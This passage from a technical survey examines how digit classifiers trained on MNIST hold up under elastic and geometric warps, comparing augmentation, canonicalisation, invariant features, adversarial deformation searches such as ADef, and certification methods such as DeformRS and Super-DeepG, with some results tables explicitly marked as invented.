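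King, Mixon and colleagues (2026), in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, also warn that complete invariance can discard information the task needs, such as the difference between a 6 and a 9. They instead pool only over similar transformations. One version compares the image with a template at twelve angles, 30 degrees apart, and takes the maximum over each group of three neighbouring angles. A small rotation changes these four maxima only slightly, but a half-turn moves them to different groups, so later layers can still distinguish the 6 from the 9.

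King and colleagues prove that, for small rotations, each pooled value changes by at most an amount proportional to the angle. But their bound for rotations does not depend on the size of the groups, so it is not evidence that pooling over three angles makes the network more stable than not pooling. Their theory covers shifts, rotations, scaling and shear of the whole image, and they leave local bending for future work.

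Their paper uses digits only as an illustration. In the main test, networks classified ellipses as closer to horizontal or to vertical. With 2,000 or more training images, the new design and an ordinary convolutional network both scored about 98% or higher. With 400, the new design scored 97.2% and the ordinary network 48.9%, which is no better than guessing. A third network, trained on rotated copies as well as the originals, did no better with 400 images, but the comparison was unfair because the copies kept their old labels after rotations of up to 60 degrees. If the angles were evenly distributed, about a third of the copies had the wrong label.

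### Diagnosing a digit classifier

Most of these methods have a record only on photographs or artificial images, so using them on MNIST classifiers is an extension.

| Measurement | Researchers | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from warped copies, compared with other digits | Bietti and Mairal | MNIST digits, without training |
| Sensitivity by layer, before and after training | Ruderman and colleagues | Photographs |
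| Smoothness of filters | Ruderman and colleagues | Photographs and warped copies of single MNIST digits |
| Channel shuffling | Tomasini and colleagues | Photographs and two-pixel images |
| Pooling over similar rotations only | King and colleagues | Ellipses and satellite images of cyclones |

For a convolutional digit classifier, the diagnosis could run as follows.

1. Measure R_f at the output. If it is close to 1 or above, as Petrini and colleagues found for LeNet on MNIST, there is no specific tolerance to bending to locate.
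2. Pass the original digits, their warped copies and copies with equally large noise through the network, and compute the same ratio at every layer.
3. Repeat this for the same design with random starting weights. Any tolerance already present comes from the design.
4. Shuffle the channels of the trained network, letting each filter keep its own bias, and measure every layer again. Average over several random shuffles.
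5. Compare the smoothness of the filters before and after training.
6. Check for excessive tolerance. A 6 and its half-turned copy should have clearly different representations, and a warped 5 should stay closer to its original than most other digits do.

Here are invented results for three convolutional layers.

| Layer | Untrained | Trained | Trained, channels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
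| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The untrained network has no specific tolerance, so all of this tolerance comes from training. The improvement at layer 2 remains after shuffling, which suggests that it comes from averaging over positions. Smoother filters in that layer would support this explanation. At layer 3, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the intact network but only to 0.4 in the shuffled one, so most of that improvement depends on how the network combines its channels.

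The first row is a check on the program. MNIST images are greyscale and have one channel, so shuffling only reorders the outputs of layer 1 and must leave its ratio unchanged. Channel shuffling does not apply in the same way to the fully connected layers at the end of networks such as LeNet, because each of their weights belongs to a position as well as a channel. For those layers, the tester can still compare the trained network with the untrained one.

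## Raising a model's tolerance and testing it again

A developer whose classifier loses too much accuracy on warped digits can add warped digits to the training set, straighten each image before classifying it, or replace the pixels with features that barely depend on geometry. Each method can raise the score in a second test, but the conclusion to draw from the same score depends on which method the developer used.

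### Training on warped digits

Simard and colleagues trained their networks on 50,000 MNIST digits, with and without distorted copies. The affine distortions in the table shift, rotate or slant the whole digit.

| Network | Distortion in training | Error on ordinary test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two layers | None | 1.6% |
| Fully connected, two layers | Affine | 1.1% |
| Fully connected, two layers | Elastic | 0.7% |
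| Convolutional | Affine | 0.6% |
| Convolutional | Elastic | 0.4% |

If the last two rates correspond to exactly 60 and 40 errors, the difference passes Yadav and Bottou's test even if the two networks have no errors in common. But the rates are rounded, so the difference could be as small as about ten errors, which might not pass.

The test digits were not warped, so the table doesn't give the networks' accuracy on warped digits. It is evidence that elastic copies resemble real handwriting closely enough to help the networks recognize it.

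In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues deformed the whole training set afresh before every pass, so their networks rarely trained on the same image twice. They used σ between 5 and 6 and α between 36 and 38, which in the plain recipe move points by 1.4 to 1.7 pixels. They also scaled the digits by up to 15–20% and rotated or slanted them by up to 15 degrees, or at most 7.5 degrees for 1 and 7, which are easy to confuse.

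Their best network was fully connected, with five hidden layers and 12 million weights. It misread 35 of the 10,000 ordinary test digits, an error of 0.35%, and its second choice was right for 30 of those. They think such a large network avoided memorising its training set because it constantly received new images. This is plausible, but they did not train a network of this size without deformations for comparison. The elastic warp may not account for most of the benefit, because a rotation of 15 degrees moves the points of a digit by about 2.1 pixels, farther than the warp does.

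Wong and colleagues measured how well warped copies substitute for real data. They started with 500 real digits per class and added either warped copies or more real digits, up to 5,000 per class. None of their three classifiers did better with warped copies than with the same number of real digits. The neural network's error was still falling when they stopped adding copies, while a support vector machine gained only a little. This comparison, too, used ordinary test digits. On warped test digits, warped copies might well help more than real ones, since ordinary handwriting contains few such bends.

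The effect of elastic training on R_f, the response to warps relative to the response to noise, is less clear. The mild effect that Petrini and colleagues found came from shifts, crops and mirroring, none of which bends a stroke. Elastic training would probably lower R_f more, at least when R_f is measured with the same kind of warp, because the training directly penalises wrong answers on images warped that way. A lower R_f would not necessarily mean a lower error on ordinary digits.

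### Retesting with an unseen generator

Suppose a developer trains a network on digits warped by blurred noise, with a smoothing width of 4 pixels and a displacement of 1 pixel, and then tests it on new digits warped by new noise with the same settings. The test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so this is an ordinary accuracy test on a dataset of warped digits. A high score means that the training worked, but it doesn't show whether the network can handle warps with a different smoothing width or displacement.

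A better retest changes the strength, smoothness and generator of the deformations, first one at a time and then together. The sine series of Petrini and colleagues is a convenient second generator. Its cutoffs of 3 and 5 are equivalent to smoothing widths of about 4.5 and 3 pixels, respectively. The error rates below are invented.

| Test warps | What differs from training | Plain network | Trained on warps | Errors removed |
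|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred noise, σ = 4, 1 pixel | Only the random draws | 4.0% | 1.0% | 75% |
| Blurred noise, σ = 4, 1.5 pixels | Strength | 8.0% | 2.8% | 65% |
| Blurred noise, σ = 8, 1 pixel | Smoothness | 3.0% | 0.9% | 70% |
| Sine series, c = 3, 1 pixel | Generator | 4.2% | 1.5% | 64% |
| Sine series, c = 5, 1.5 pixels | All three | 12.0% | 7.2% | 40% |

In this example, training removed three quarters of the errors on the kind of warp it used, but only 40% of those on an unfamiliar kind. The 40% figure is the better estimate of what the network has learned about warping in general. The displacements should be averaged over the central 20-by-20-pixel box, because the sine series keeps the border fixed.

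The retest needs a few precautions:

- The plain network should train for as many steps as the other one. Otherwise the comparison also measures the effect of longer training.
- Both networks should classify the blurred, unwarped control images. Every warped training image has slightly softened strokes, so part of the gain may be tolerance to blur, and changing the generator does not reveal this if both generators use bilinear interpolation.
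- The developer should fix the training settings before the retest. If the retest score decides which α to train with, the second generator is no longer unseen.

Even the change in the last row of the table is modest, since both generators produce smooth fields with normally distributed shifts. Deforming the digits with a thin-plate spline fitted to random control points would be a harder test because it would also rotate and slant them.

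### Straightening the image first

In *Diffeomorphism-Equivariant Neural Networks*, Oettinger, Shumaylov and colleagues (2026) leave the classifier as it is and try to undo the warp. They presented their method, DiffeoNN, at the machine-learning conference ICML under the title *Towards Diffeomorphism-Equivariant Neural Networks via Canonicalization*. Canonicalisation means replacing each image with a standard version of itself. The program handles each input as follows.

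1. It starts with a stationary velocity field v. A small neural network represents the field, and scaling and squaring turns it into a deformation.
2. It deforms the input and computes an energy, a number that is low if the result looks like an ordinary training digit and the deformation is gentle.
3. It adjusts v slightly to lower the energy, and repeats this 100 times.
4. It passes the resulting image to the classifier.

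For the MNIST experiment, the energy was

E = 0.01 E_VAE + 0.01 E_adv + ‖∇v‖² + 10 Σ max(0, −J).

The first two terms come from networks trained beforehand. E_VAE uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image to ten numbers and rebuilds the image from them. It was trained on ordinary digits, so it rebuilds unusual shapes badly and gives them a high energy. E_adv uses a discriminator, a network that learned to tell ordinary digits from randomly warped ones. The third term penalises velocities that vary sharply across the image.

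The last term penalises folding, where the Jacobian determinant J is negative. A pixel with J = 0.8 adds nothing to the energy, and one with J = −0.3 adds 3. In exact arithmetic a smooth velocity field cannot fold the image, so this term mainly guards against errors on the pixel grid.

Without the last two terms, the method would in principle be fully invariant. Two warped versions of one digit can be deformed into exactly the same set of images, so the image with the lowest energy is the same for both. The penalty on v breaks this symmetry because it is larger when a strongly warped digit is deformed into that image. Oettinger and colleagues acknowledge this and add that 100 steps do not find the exact minimum, but they consider both effects small in practice.

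Full invariance would be a problem for reading digits because a diffeomorphism can turn a 6 into a 9. The energy favors any image that looks like a training digit, even if it isn't the digit the writer intended. Oettinger and colleagues therefore had the classifier count holes instead. A 1 has none, a 0 has one and an 8 has two, and no diffeomorphism can change the number of holes.

On 100 warped MNIST digits, the plain hole counter had an accuracy of 0.68. DiffeoNN raised this to 0.82, the same accuracy as a hole counter trained on both original and warped digits. The plain counter's result is worse than it looks because the digits 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 normally have no holes and make up 51% of the MNIST test set. A program that always answers "none" would therefore score at least about 0.51, and up to 0.61 if all the 4s are open at the top.

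The gain of 14 digits would be significant by Yadav and Bottou's rule even if DiffeoNN and the plain classifier never failed on the same digit. DiffeoNN and augmentation each made 18 errors, but if these fell on different digits, the true difference could be almost 12 percentage points in either direction. Augmentation was clearly better in a second task, outlining the lungs in warped chest X-rays. The average overlap with the correct outline was 0.876 for the plain network, 0.884 for DiffeoNN and 0.923 for augmentation.

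DiffeoNN also needs to be retested on deformations from a generator not used in training. Although its classifier trains only on ordinary digits, its discriminator trains on warped images. In an experiment with drawings of squares, Oettinger and colleagues made these training images with deformations similar to those in the test set, and the digit experiment followed the same design. The method may therefore have learned to recognise the traces of one generator.

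A score for DiffeoNN measures the straightening step and the classifier together. To separate the two, a tester can also run ordinary digits through the whole system, since unnecessary straightening may damage those digits. If the task is to name the digit, people should also read a sample of the straightened images. If a 1 comes out as a 7, the straightening has failed, and a better classifier would not fix the error. For naming digits, the penalty on v would have to be strong enough to prevent such changes but weak enough to let the program undo real warps, and the hole-counting experiment does not test that balance.

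Testing also takes a lot of computation. Four strengths, two smoothing widths and five draws for each of 10,000 digits make 400,000 images, which require 40 million optimisation steps. A network trained on warped digits takes no more computation to run than a plain one.

### Features that ignore the position and slant of a digit

The normalised Radon cumulative distribution transform, which Beckmann and colleagues developed for recognising watermarks in old paper, computes a description of an image that does not change under affine transformations, so it needs neither warped training images nor a search.

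1. Treat the grey values as amounts of ink and scale them so that they add up to 1.
2. Choose a direction and add up the ink along parallel lines, which gives a one-dimensional profile of the digit. Repeat this for many directions. This is the Radon transform, also used in medical tomography.
3. Describe each profile by its quantiles: the position below which 10% of the ink lies, then 20%, and so on.
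4. Subtract the mean of each profile and divide by its standard deviation.
5. At each quantile, take either the maximum or the average over all directions.

Step 4 removes shifts and changes of size. If a profile has equal amounts of ink at positions 2, 4 and 6, its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is about 1.63, so the normalised positions are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Stretching the profile to twice its width and shifting it by 3 moves the ink to 7, 11 and 15, which gives the same normalised positions.

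Rotating or slanting the digit moves each profile to a different direction, with some shifting and stretching. The maximum over all directions does not depend on which profile belongs to which direction, so it stays the same. The average is fully invariant only to shifts, rotations and uniform scaling. Slanting crowds some directions together, which changes their weight in the average.

Bending does change the features, but Beckmann and colleagues prove a limit. If a bend moves the ink by a typical distance ε, the averaged features change by at most

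4ε / c₀,

where c₀ is the standard deviation of the narrowest profile and ε must be less than half of c₀. For a round 0 with a radius of 7 pixels, c₀ is about 5 pixels, so a bend of one pixel changes the features by at most 0.8. The features of two images can never differ by more than 2, so this is a loose limit. For a straight 1 that is two pixels wide, c₀ is only about 0.6 pixels, and the theorem does not cover a one-pixel bend at all.

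Beckmann and colleagues tested bending on twelve synthetic symbols, with ten altered versions of each. They also rotated the images by random angles, shifted them, and scaled and slanted them slightly. The classifier picked the original symbol whose features were most similar to those of the altered image. The table gives its accuracy with 128 directions, and the second column rescales the size of the bends to the width of an MNIST image.

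| Bends | Size on a 28-pixel image | Pixel distance | Radon features without step 4 or 5 | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.3% | 19.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate, up to 2 waves | 0.3–0.8 pixels | 5.8% | 16.7% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Strong, up to 2 waves | 0.9–1.4 pixels | 6.7% | 12.5% | 81.7% | 92.5% |
| Moderate, up to 4 waves | 0.3–0.8 pixels | 7.5% | 20.0% | 90.0% | 92.5% |

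The two older methods fail in every row, including the one without bends, so the rotation causes their failure. Both versions in the last two columns tolerate moderate, broad bends almost perfectly. They lose accuracy when the bends become stronger or narrower, but the average loses less than the maximum.

The features need very few labelled examples. With moderate bends and much stronger slanting, the maximum version classified 99.0% of the images correctly from five labelled images per symbol and 99.6% from ten. The average version reached 90.6% and 96.2%, as expected given its weakness to slanting.

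Real digits were much harder to classify. On MNIST digits that Beckmann and colleagues had rotated by any angle, scaled and shifted, but not bent, the maximum version scored 56% with 11 training digits per class and 65% with 50. Some errors were unavoidable because a rotated 6 can look exactly like a 9, but guessing between those two digits would lower the score by only about ten percentage points. Most of the other errors probably arose because people write a 4 or a 7 in several ways, whereas each synthetic symbol has a single underlying shape. Beckmann and colleagues did not compare their features with a neural network, so it is unclear how well a network trained on rotated copies would do with so few digits.

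Such features make part of the deformation test trivial, because every random field contains some shift, rotation and stretching of the whole digit, and the maximum version ignores these by design. At a smoothing width of 20 pixels they account for most of the movement, so a near-perfect score would be little evidence that a classifier handles bending. A tester can find the affine map that best fits each field over the central box, subtract it, and report the displacement that remains. Comparing classifiers at equal remaining displacement shows how well each handles bending. The tester should also report the accuracy on upright 6s and 9s separately.

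### From noise to bending

A network that tolerates one kind of alteration may not tolerate another. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* makes this comparison directly, using Fashion-MNIST's images of clothing rather than digits. The method passes clean and altered images through a trained convolutional network and records how the values in its second layer differ. It then adds random noise to that layer, with the same pattern of correlations as those differences, and retrains the later layers on clean images.

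This raised accuracy on images with Gaussian pixel noise from 59% to 82%, and on images with motion blur from 30% to 64%. Accuracy on elastically deformed images fell by two points, as described earlier, even though the noise pattern came from elastic deformations. Uncorrelated noise made no difference on deformed images, although it helped against some kinds of pixel noise. Patterns taken from other alterations did about as well on deformed images as the matching pattern, which gave no benefit.

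The deformations came from torchvision with α = 52.5. At the default smoothing width of 5, this gives a displacement of about 1.2 pixels, well within the useful range for small images. One reason for the poor result may be that there was less to gain, since the unprotected network already did better on deformed images than on any of the other 13 kinds of altered or attacked images. The result cannot be explained only by the deformations being geometric, because accuracy on rotated images more than doubled. Rotations differ only in angle, whereas each elastic field changes the image in a different way, and a single noise pattern may not be able to represent them all.

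Tolerance to bending does not guarantee tolerance to noise either. For the maximum version of the Radon features, adding moderate bends to the affine changes lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point with ten training images per symbol. Scattering four to seven small white discs over the images reduced accuracy to 65%, even though these images were less slanted. A disc far from the symbol adds ink at the end of a profile, which shifts the profile's mean and increases its standard deviation, so step 4 moves every quantile.

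## Comparing random deformations with the worst ones

Accuracy on random warps is an average over warps. Worst-case accuracy is the share of digits that a classifier classifies correctly under every allowed warp. It cannot exceed the average over the same warps, but it can be far below it.

Suppose 1% of the allowed warps of a particular 9 fool a network. One random draw misses them 99% of the time, and 100 independent draws all miss them with probability 0.99^100, or 37%.

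| Share of warps that fool the network | Missed by 1 draw | By 10 draws | By 100 draws | By 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If n random warps of a digit produce no error, the tester has 95% confidence only that the network misclassifies fewer than about 3/n of that digit's warps, which is 3% after 100 draws. If the network misclassifies every test digit under 1% of its warps, a rate within that bound, its accuracy is 99% on random warps and zero in the worst case. A network that misclassifies 1% of the digits under every warp and makes no other errors also scores 99% on random warps, but its worst-case accuracy is 99%.

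### Rotations and shifts on a grid

To measure this gap, a tester needs a small enough set of warps to search almost completely. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) used rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis. Each warp has only three parameters, so the researchers could try a grid of 775 warps (31 angles and 5 by 5 shifts) on every digit. They compared the grid with one random draw, the worst of ten random draws, and a gradient search. The gradient search changes the three parameters in 200 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error.

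| Training of the MNIST network | Unaltered digits | One random draw | Worst of 10 draws | Gradient search | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| Against worst-case pixel changes | 98.65% | 88.02% | 51.18% | 81.23% | 1.20% |
| With random rotations and shifts | 99.53% | 99.35% | 98.33% | 98.78% | 95.79% |

The ordinary network classifies 94% of randomly warped digits correctly, but it classifies only 26% of the digits correctly at every grid point. If all digits were equally vulnerable, it would classify about 55% of them (0.942^10) correctly in all ten random draws. The measured figure is higher, at 73%, because the failures are concentrated in some of the digits. About a tenth of the digits that the network classifies correctly without warping are misclassified at a fifth or more of the grid points.

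The grid also contains more extreme warps than the random draws. Of its 25 shifts, 16 reach the 3-pixel limit on at least one axis, so part of the drop to 26% comes from testing larger movements.

Shifts and rotations also reduce accuracy much more together than separately. On the grid, the ordinary network's accuracy is 89.80% with shifts alone, 70.98% with rotations alone and 26.02% with both, so testing each separately would have missed most of the weakness.

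The gradient search did worse than ten random draws on all three networks. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the error as a function of angle and shift, and found many small peaks for photographs and large flat regions for digits. In a flat region, the gradient gives the search no useful direction. A failed gradient search is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

Training on random rotations and shifts removed most of the problem on MNIST. Training on the worst of ten random warps of each digit raised accuracy on the grid slightly more, to 97.32%. These networks were trained and tested on the same kind of warp, so their scores don't show how well they handle bending.

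### How ADef searches for a displacement field

Grid search is impossible for free displacement fields. A field on a 28×28-pixel image has 1,568 shifts, two per pixel, and trying five values for each would mean testing about 10^1096 fields. ADef, the method of Alaifari and colleagues, instead treats the network's response as linear, solves the resulting simpler problem, and repeats.

1. For a wrong digit, take its score minus the score of the correct digit. This gap g is negative as long as the network prefers the correct digit.
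2. Compute how fast g changes with a small shift at each pixel. Call this list of sensitivities D.
3. Find the smallest field, in the least-squares sense, that would bring g to zero if the response were linear:

   τ = −(g / Σ|D|²) D.

4. Do this for all nine wrong digits and keep the field whose largest shift is smallest.
5. Warp the digit. If the network still reads it correctly, start again from the warped image.

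Suppose the gap is −3 and only two shifts matter, with sensitivities of 2 and 1 per pixel. The formula gives shifts of 3/5 × 2 = 1.2 pixels and 3/5 × 1 = 0.6 pixels, which close the gap because 2 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. The network's real response is not linear, so ADef needed an average of 7.0 rounds on one MNIST network and 4.4 on the other.

Each sensitivity is the product of the network's response to a pixel's brightness and the slope of the grey values at that pixel. It is zero on blank paper and inside solid ink, where the grey values are constant, so ADef mostly moves the edges of strokes.

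The linear approximation also helps explain why random fields are so much weaker than the worst ones. The gap changes fastest when the field is proportional to D. A random field of equal size typically changes it 1/√N as much, where N is the number of values that describe the field. For 1,568 free shifts, that is 2.5%. Random fields come much closer to the worst case when they are limited to broad bends. The sine series with a cutoff of 3 has eight coefficients, which raises the figure to 35% if size means the squared gradient.

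### ADef's results on MNIST and its measure of size

ADef caused both of Alaifari and colleagues' MNIST networks to misclassify more than 99% of the digits they had originally classified correctly, leaving an accuracy below 0.5%. Both were small convolutional networks trained without warped digits, so this 2018 result is not an estimate for current classifiers.

The ADef paper measures a deformation field by its largest shift at any pixel and counts an attack as successful only if this shift is at most 3 pixels. The largest shift can't be compared directly with the root-mean-square displacement. In blurred noise with a smoothing width of 4 pixels, the largest shift is somewhat less than twice the root-mean-square value, so ADef's average largest shift of 1.2 pixels on one of the networks corresponds to a random field with a root-mean-square displacement of roughly 0.7 pixels.

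The size of the deformation needed to fool the network depends on which wrong answer it is made to give. For one 9, a deformation with a maximum shift of 0.57 pixels was enough to make the network answer 4, while 7 took 1.15 pixels and 1 took 2.53. Some deformed digits began to look like the digit the network reported. In one example, the top of a 4 had curved inwards to resemble a 9. The correct label for such an image may have changed.

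### Training against pixel changes or against ADef

Alaifari and colleagues also trained two versions of each network on attacked images, one against ADef and the other against projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD is a search that can change the grey value of every pixel by up to 0.3.

| Network | Trained against | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Misled by PGD | Misled by ADef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
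| A | PGD | 98.36% | 5.81% | 6.67% |
| A | ADef | 98.95% | 100% | 54.16% |
| B | PGD | 98.74% | 5.84% | 20.35% |
| B | ADef | 98.79% | 100% | 45.07% |

In the gradient search, training against pixel changes appeared to protect the networks from deformations better than training against deformations did, but the rotation experiment gives reason to doubt this. In that experiment, the gradient search also made the network trained against pixel changes look slightly more robust than the ordinary one (81% against 80%), while the grid search reversed the order (1% against 26%).

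ADef also follows gradients, so it may have failed on the PGD-trained networks even though deformation fields that fool them exist. Training against pixel changes can make a digit network round grey values to black or white, which removes the gradual response that a gradient search needs. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, shifts alone reduced the accuracy of the network trained this way to 34.13%. Of the 25 shifts on the grid, 13 were within ADef's limit of 3 pixels.

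This is inconclusive because the two groups used different networks and the failures may have come mainly from the larger diagonal shifts. Running the grid of shifts on Alaifari and colleagues' networks would be a simple check.

### Are ADef's fields as smooth as the random ones?

On MNIST, ADef smooths its fields twice with a Gaussian half a pixel wide, which is equivalent to smoothing once with a width of about 0.7 pixels. The random test described earlier uses widths of 4 to 8 pixels. Random noise smoothed at a width of 0.7 pixels would have a correlation of about 0.61 between adjacent shifts, compared with 0.98 at a width of 4. ADef's fields are not random noise, but they can change sharply between the edge of a stroke and the paper beside it.

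A comparison of ADef with random elastic warps therefore combines the effect of searching with the effect of roughness. Alaifari and colleagues varied the blur only on photographs, using the Inception-v3 network. ADef's success rate fell from 99.12% without blur to 95.91% at 2 pixels, 86.66% at 4 and 67.54% at 8, while the largest shift, averaged over images, rose from 0.53 to 1.17 pixels. Smoothness made the search harder, but the experiment did not test bends as broad as those in the random test. The photographs were 299 pixels wide, so even the 8-pixel blur corresponds to only 0.75 pixels on a digit.

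A fair comparison on MNIST would set ADef's blur to about 2.8 pixels, so that applying it twice gives 4 pixels. One could also search directly over the eight coefficients of the sine series, starting from the most damaging of many random draws. Both searches should have the same limit on displacement as the random test.

### Kinks in the linear approximation

ADef's linear step has a further weakness when the warp uses bilinear interpolation. If a soft stroke has grey values 0.5, 1 and 0.5, shifting it by t pixels in either direction changes the middle value to 1 − 0.5|t|. The slopes on either side of t = 0 average to zero, so a linear approximation predicts no change, although the value falls in both directions.

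Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, analysed this for rotation combined with translation. If the rotation moves the middle pixel 0.3 pixels to the right and the translation moves it 0.3 pixels to the left, nothing changes. But adding the separately measured responses predicts a loss of 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. Their formula corrects this by keeping the absolute values but computing them from the combined movement.

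A search for warps that change the network's answer succeeded on 51 of 512 CIFAR-10 photographs with the joint formula and on 41 with the formula that adds separate responses. Bounja and Sakat did not test MNIST or elastic warps, and they do not claim that the method guarantees robustness. The kinks are a plausible source of error in ADef's first step, since every pixel of an unwarped image lies exactly on the grid. Repeating the step from the warped image may correct part of the error.

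### Guarantees for small displacement fields

A search can find a warp that fools a classifier, but only a certificate can prove that no warp up to a stated size will. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) computes the lowest and highest grey value that each pixel can reach if it moves by at most δ pixels along each axis. A solver then checks whether any image within these ranges could change the network's answer. An optional limit γ on the difference between the shifts of neighbouring pixels excludes images that only a rough deformation field could produce.

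The table gives the certified accuracy of a small MNIST network on 100 digits.

| Largest shift per axis, δ | No smoothness limit | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 pixels | 97% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| 0.4 pixels | 89% | 91% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5 pixels | 76% | 85% | 88% | 89% |

Smoothness clearly helps, but the displacements are small. At γ = 0.001, the shifts at opposite corners differ by at most about 0.05 pixels, so the field is almost a translation. The deformations in the γ = 0.1 column are closer to real bending.

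An uncertified digit may still be safe. In the top row, the certified share falls from 99% to 98% as the smoothness limit becomes stricter. The stricter limit allows fewer warps, so the network cannot have become less robust. The solver must have failed to finish the proof, probably because it had only five minutes per image. On another network, with no smoothness limit, certified accuracy fell from 91% at 0.3 pixels to 5% at 0.9.

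### Certification by voting

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) uses randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote among the network's predictions on many randomly warped copies of it.

1. Train a network on randomly warped digits.
2. Warp the test digit with random Gaussian shifts of standard deviation σ, classify 100 copies and pick the most frequent answer.
3. Classify 100,000 more copies to find a lower limit p_A on the share of votes for that answer. Let p_B be an upper limit on the share of any other answer.
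4. Compute the guaranteed radius

   R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

   where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

The guarantee holds because an extra deformation only shifts the centre of the distribution of random warps. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap so much that the votes cannot change much. With σ = 1.4 pixels, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 1.4 × 1.645, or 2.3 pixels. Any deformation smaller than that leaves the winning class unchanged, including one chosen by a search to cause an error.

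For general displacement fields on MNIST, Alfarra and colleagues report 90% certified accuracy at a radius of 2 pixels. This radius is the square root of the sum of all squared shifts in the image. Dividing it by 28, the square root of the number of pixels, gives a root-mean-square displacement of 0.07 pixels, far below the half pixel at which a random test becomes informative. Shifting the whole image by 2 pixels would require a radius of 56. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that the certified fields are generally imperceptible.

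They get larger deformations by restricting the fields to a few broad cosine waves, with four coefficients per axis. The certified accuracy is again 90%, at a radius of 0.2 in the coefficients. The size of this radius in pixels depends on how the program scales the waves. If a coefficient is the height of its wave, 0.2 corresponds to up to 2.8 pixels on a digit. If the scaling instead preserves the sum of squares, the root-mean-square displacement is only 0.1 pixels. Their pictures show clearly visible bends, which fits the first scaling, but a published result should give the displacement in pixels.

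The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the underlying network, and the calculation for each image has a 0.1% chance of giving an invalid guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that an attacker can change only the parameters of the deformation and that the program still has the original image. If the attacker submits an image that is already warped, the program has to warp it a second time, and two successive warps with interpolation do not generally equal one combined warp.

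Voting alone does not make a fragile network robust. When Engstrom and colleagues took a vote over randomly rotated and shifted copies, their ordinary MNIST network's accuracy on the grid fell from 26.02% to 18.80%. The networks in DeformRS, by contrast, were trained on the kinds of warp used in their vote.

### Certificates for rotation, scaling, shear and translation

The newest of these certificates, Super-DeepG, covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, but not elastic deformations. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present it in *Certified geometric robustness*. They developed it with aircraft that detect runways while landing in mind, and they consider a probabilistic guarantee insufficient for that use.

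For rotation, Super-DeepG divides the range of angles into short intervals. In each interval, it samples some angles and draws one straight line below and another above a pixel's grey values at those angles. It then calculates how fast the grey value can change between samples and moves the lines far enough apart to enclose the pixel's value at every angle in the interval. A verifier follows these bounds through the network and checks whether the correct digit's lowest possible score exceeds every other digit's highest.

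On the first 100 MNIST test digits, Super-DeepG certified 98% for all rotations of up to 30 degrees, including every digit that the network classified correctly without rotation. Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per digit on a GPU, while the older DeepG took 211 seconds on a CPU. For shifts of up to one pixel along each axis, Super-DeepG certified 98% on another network, which classified 99% correctly without shifts.

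The certified share depends heavily on the width of the intervals. For the same network and the same rotations, it was 98% with intervals of 1 degree but only 86% with intervals of 6 degrees. The 12-point difference came from loose bounds, since the finer calculation proved those digits safe.

Separate certificates for rotation and translation also do not cover the two applied together, and the grid experiment showed how much worse the combination can be. Super-DeepG's mathematics extends to combinations, but its MNIST results are for one transformation at a time.

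### When to use a random test, a search or a certificate

A random test is enough when the warps do not depend on the classifier and the harm depends on the total number of errors. Sorting mail and reading ordinary forms meet these conditions, provided that the random warps resemble the real variation. A tester who has already tried five random warps per digit can also report, without further testing, the share of digits that the classifier reads correctly under all five. If this share is far below the average accuracy, it suggests that many digits have a weakness that more draws would find.

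A search for the worst warp is necessary when someone may choose the warp deliberately, as with an altered amount on a cheque, or when a single rare error would have serious consequences. The search should use the same limits on displacement and smoothness as the random test, and combine random draws with gradient steps. For rotations and shifts, a grid search works better. People should then read the images that fooled the classifier, because a search tends to find warps that change which digit the image shows.

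Certification is worth the effort when a claim must cover every warp in a defined set. On MNIST, certification is practical for rotations and small shifts. For general smooth fields, the certified displacements are still at or below the lower end of the range where the random test is useful.

A search and a certificate are most informative together because they bound worst-case accuracy from above and below. If a search leaves 80% of a set of digits correctly classified, and a deterministic certificate covers 60% of the same digits for the same network and set of warps, the worst-case accuracy on those digits is between 60% and 80%. A better search can narrow this range by lowering the upper bound, as can a more precise certificate by raising the lower bound. Accuracy on random warps cannot replace the lower bound, however many warps the tester draws.
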